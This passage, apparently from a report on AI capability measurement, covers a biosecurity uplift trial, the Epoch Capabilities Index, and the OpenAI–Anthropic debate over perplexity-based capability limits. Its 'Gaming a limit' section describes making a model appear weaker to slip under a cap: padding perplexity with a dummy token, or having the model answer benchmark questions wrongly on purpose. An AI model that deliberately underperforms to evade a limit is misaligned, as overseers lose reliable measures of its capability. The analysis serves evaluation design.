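On the other reading, a single trial cannot rule out a serious risk. The interval for the main result includes a large benefit, and most of the other results suggest some help. Safety policy is also less concerned with the average beginner than with a few unusually able or persistent people, and a study of 153 volunteers may not include any of them. Someone outside the trial could work for longer than eight weeks, ask other people for help or use software built to get more out of the models. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case.

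The first reading concerns what the test measures and the second concerns how much risk remains, so both can be true. The trial is a good reason not to convert a virology score directly into an estimate of danger, but a much weaker reason to relax precautions for models released a year or more later, especially since relaxing them wrongly could do far more harm than unnecessary caution.

A larger trial with current models would help with the second question. It would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12.3%. Giving participants more time might be cheaper. If more people in both groups finished, a trial the size of Active Site's would be more informative.

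## One number for general capability: pooled benchmarks and text prediction

Any single benchmark may have leaked questions, a faulty grader or an odd choice of tasks. Researchers can pool many benchmarks in the hope that their faults average out. They can also use a measure that involves no questions, such as how well a model predicts text. Both methods summarise a model's general capability in one number. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed publicly about using text prediction scores to limit AI development.

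### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A plain average of the scores is misleading, because models are run on different benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. The ECI instead estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. The method resembles item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare pupils who had sat different exams.

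Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(*C*_m − *D*_b))),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model should score 50% when its ability equals the difficulty. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with ability. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. Going from an expected score of 20% to one of 80% takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

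Epoch chooses the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores, and gives each ability a range of plausible values. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum.

This method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model A took only benchmark X and scored 80%, while model B took only benchmark Y and scored 50%. A third model took both, scoring 73% on X and 27% on Y. If both slopes are 0.1, a model's ability minus the benchmark's difficulty is ln(score / (1 − score)) / 0.1. The comparison then goes as follows:

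1. The third model is 10 points above the difficulty of X and 10 points below that of Y, so Y is 20 points harder than X.
2. Model A is 13.9 points above the difficulty of X.
3. Model B is level with the difficulty of Y, which puts it 20 points above the difficulty of X.

B is therefore about six points ahead of A, although its score was 30 percentage points lower. The formula predicts that B would score 88% on X and A would score 35% on Y.

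The result depends heavily on the third model. If leaked answers had raised its score on X from 50% to 73%, Y would really be only 10 points harder than X, and A would be about four points ahead of B. The leak would have reversed the order of A and B, even though neither had seen the answers. In the real index, many models link the benchmarks, so one inflated score matters much less. Epoch also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

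### Checking one benchmark against the rest

An evaluator can use the index to look for suspicious scores. A model with an ECI of 150 is expected to score about 72% on ARC-AGI. Suppose the standard deviation of scores around the prediction is 10 points for a model expected to score 50%. By Epoch's formula for this noise, the standard deviation would be 9 points for a model expected to score 72%. A score of 95% would then be about two and a half standard deviations above the prediction, and the evaluator should ask whether the model had seen the puzzles in training. For this check, the evaluator should calculate the ECI without ARC-AGI, because otherwise the suspicious score would raise the prediction.

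An unexpected score can also be genuine. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. An unexpected score is a good reason to write new questions for that field, but not a sufficient reason to reject the result.

Pooling reduces only the errors that differ from one benchmark to another. Suppose each benchmark's error has an independent part with a standard deviation of 10 points and a part common to all benchmarks with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average of *k* benchmarks then has a standard error of √(5² + 10²/*k*). This is 11.2 points for one benchmark and 5.2 for 41, and it never falls below 5, however many benchmarks are added.

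An error that favours one model across all the benchmarks raises that model's ECI. If training on test-like material multiplied a model's odds of a right answer by 1.5 on every benchmark, and all the slopes were 0.1, its ability would appear to rise by about four points.

A shared error that helps every model equally does not distort the ranking. Benchmarks usually give complete instructions, for instance, while people at work often leave things out. If complete instructions help all models by the same amount, the calculation treats the benchmarks as easier and leaves the gaps between models unchanged. But nobody could tell from the index how much worse the models do with incomplete instructions. Epoch's uncertainty ranges do not cover either kind of shared error, because the calculation uses only benchmark scores.

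### Why scores rise together

A single index summarises benchmarks well only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Statisticians call this pattern a strong common factor. It lets an evaluator predict a model's score on a benchmark it has not taken from its other scores. But a common factor does not show that the models have one general ability that causes all the scores.

Larger models tend to do better on most tests. If two skills each have a correlation of 0.9 with model size and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other will be 0.81, but it will be zero among models of the same size. Skills can also be correlated because models share training data or because developers all work towards the same well-known benchmarks.

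The pattern also depends on who takes the tests. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but close to chance on difficult science questions such as GPQA's. Many models do the opposite. No single index can rank people and models correctly on both tests, so the analysis estimates four separate abilities for each.

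In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, Kearns (2025) tested how much of the common factor is due to model size. Kearns compared three ways of estimating a few capabilities from many scores, using Open LLM Leaderboard results on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

| Statistical model | Use of model size | Allows for measurement error |
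|---|---|---|
| Latent factor model, from social science | Ignores it | Yes |
| Observational scaling law, from computer science | Replaces it with capabilities extracted from the scores | No |
| Structured capabilities model, Kearns's combination | Size influences capabilities, which influence scores | Yes |

The latent factor model produced one dominant factor that appeared to be a stand-in for model size. Psychologists can usually ignore this problem, because people have nothing like a parameter count that predicts their scores on every test. The main component in the scaling-law approach also follows size. That approach fits as much of the variation in the scores as possible, including the noise, so it overfits the observed benchmarks.

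Kearns's combined model removed the dominant factor and fit better than the latent factor model on measures that penalise complexity. It also predicted scores on unseen tasks more accurately than the scaling-law approach. This is good evidence that a factor extracted from scores alone may mostly reflect model size. It is weaker evidence that the new capabilities are real abilities, because capabilities that better predict benchmark scores may not predict success at work. The method also requires each AI model's size, which the companies with the strongest models rarely publish.

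The ECI calculation includes no assumptions about model size or computing power. This keeps it simple but prevents the index from separating a broad ability from the effects of scale.

### When two indices agree

Growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October of that year. The two measures have some different sources of error, since METR's depends on how long people take to do the tasks and Epoch's does not. But both rely largely on easily checked tasks, which best suit the reinforcement learning that developers were then adopting. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that progress sped up on such tasks than that it sped up on work in general.

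*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the more basic objection that benchmark scores can rank models but not measure the gaps between them, so they cannot settle whether progress is speeding up. The ECI has equal units only because Epoch assumes a logistic curve. If Epoch stretched the top of the scale, for both abilities and difficulties, and changed the curve to match, the index would predict exactly the same scores. The models would stay in the same order, but a steady trend could turn into an accelerating one.

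METR now has a pooled index too, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues report alongside the time horizon in their November 2026 update. The MCI has its own statistical model, but a pooled index adds independent evidence to a time horizon only to the extent that the two use different tasks.

### Predicting text

Perplexity avoids tasks altogether. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text that it has not seen. If *p*_i is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, the perplexity over *N* tokens is

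exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*_i).

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities, so an average probability of one in eight per token gives a perplexity of 8. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report its logarithm, which they call log-perplexity or pretraining loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress in AI comes mostly from better prediction, or equivalently from better compression. A good predictor can be used to store text in less space because likely tokens need shorter codes. For example, a token with a probability of one in two takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in eight takes three. Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards.

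Perplexity is a very useful cross-check on benchmarks because it needs no answer key, grader or harness. OpenAI calculates it on its own private code, which is unlikely to have leaked. In remarks quoted in the web notes *GPT-4.5*, OpenAI staff call this code "a very good held out" and joke that a model is its loss on the company's code.

OpenAI puts log-perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the average probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76.

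Most of the improvement is recent. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so perplexity evidently did not reflect most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

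The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change may be an artefact of the measurement. The test text is code, and recent models train on more code than earlier ones. OpenAI also acknowledges that there is little test text. Mowshowitz doubts this explains the change but does not rule it out.

### A limit based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up Pachocki's idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

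*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the post describes perplexity as the "closest approximation of model IQ". The post bases the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do, but gives no value for that limit. It also does not say who would check that companies complied or what would happen if one did not.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining.

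Kaplan's evidence comes largely from OpenAI's models. The table gives their losses and their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) and *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026). According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, this version uses Epoch's method but adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
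|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 index points apart. On a benchmark with WeirdML's slope and a difficulty halfway between the two models, they would score 29% and 71%. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is 12 points higher on the index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their index scores were 130, 133 and 140.

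Outsiders cannot fully check these index scores, because some of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. But an analysis of other models using Epoch's public index, ECI, supports the same conclusion. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A linear formula using only each base model's log-perplexity and the finished model's release date explained 90% of the variation in ECI.

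At a fixed perplexity, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best such models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of the pace would remain if perplexity stopped improving. Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' models. Progress could be faster than this under a real cap, because companies would put more effort into the later stages of training.

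Ivanov also measured perplexity on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and the choice of text made little difference to the result. This weakens the objection that OpenAI's figures come only from code, but OpenAI's own trend might still look different on other text.

### Gaming a limit

Developers normally want high benchmark scores, so evaluators check for inflated ones. A capability limit reverses the incentive, because a company that wants to keep building stronger models benefits if they appear weaker. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it assigns zero probability to some of the text, but it could be extremely capable.

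A company could achieve a smaller effect by training a model to give 10% probability at every position to a meaningless token that never occurs in real text. If the real tokens' probabilities all fell by a tenth, log-perplexity would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A model at 0.76 would then score about 0.865, close to GPT-4.5. The company's software could discard the token whenever the model produced it, so users would lose nothing.

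An auditor with access to the model would catch this easily. Kaplan's second objection is that companies can also shift the figure in subtler ways, by changing how they set up training or format the test, and these changes may be harder to detect. Each company also measures loss with its own text and code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not their levels. A common limit would need a common test, and once companies knew the test text, they could train on it or avoid training on anything similar.

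Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on loss would encourage smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. He proposes several measures instead: a capability index for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. External auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. The ECI would capture the gains from reinforcement learning that perplexity misses, but a company could also lower a model's ECI by having it answer questions wrongly on purpose.

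Perplexity still has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because it reflects improvements in pretraining efficiency, which can produce a better model with the same amount of computing. According to Faisal's account of the reply, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

### What a disagreement with perplexity means

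Leaked benchmark answers and lenient graders cannot improve a model's predictions of private code, so perplexity is more independent of any one benchmark than the other benchmarks are. But if a model's benchmark scores rise while its perplexity stays the same, the cause could equally be contamination or successful reinforcement learning. Someone who used perplexity to judge the benchmarks would have dismissed o3's lead over GPT-4o as inflated.

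The opposite disagreement, a much lower loss with unremarkable scores, may be more useful. Such a model may have abilities that further training and better elicitation could bring out, so evaluators have reason to test it more thoroughly. But they cannot tell from the loss which abilities to expect. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70, but evaluators would still need separate tests to find out whether a model at that level could repair software or advise patients.
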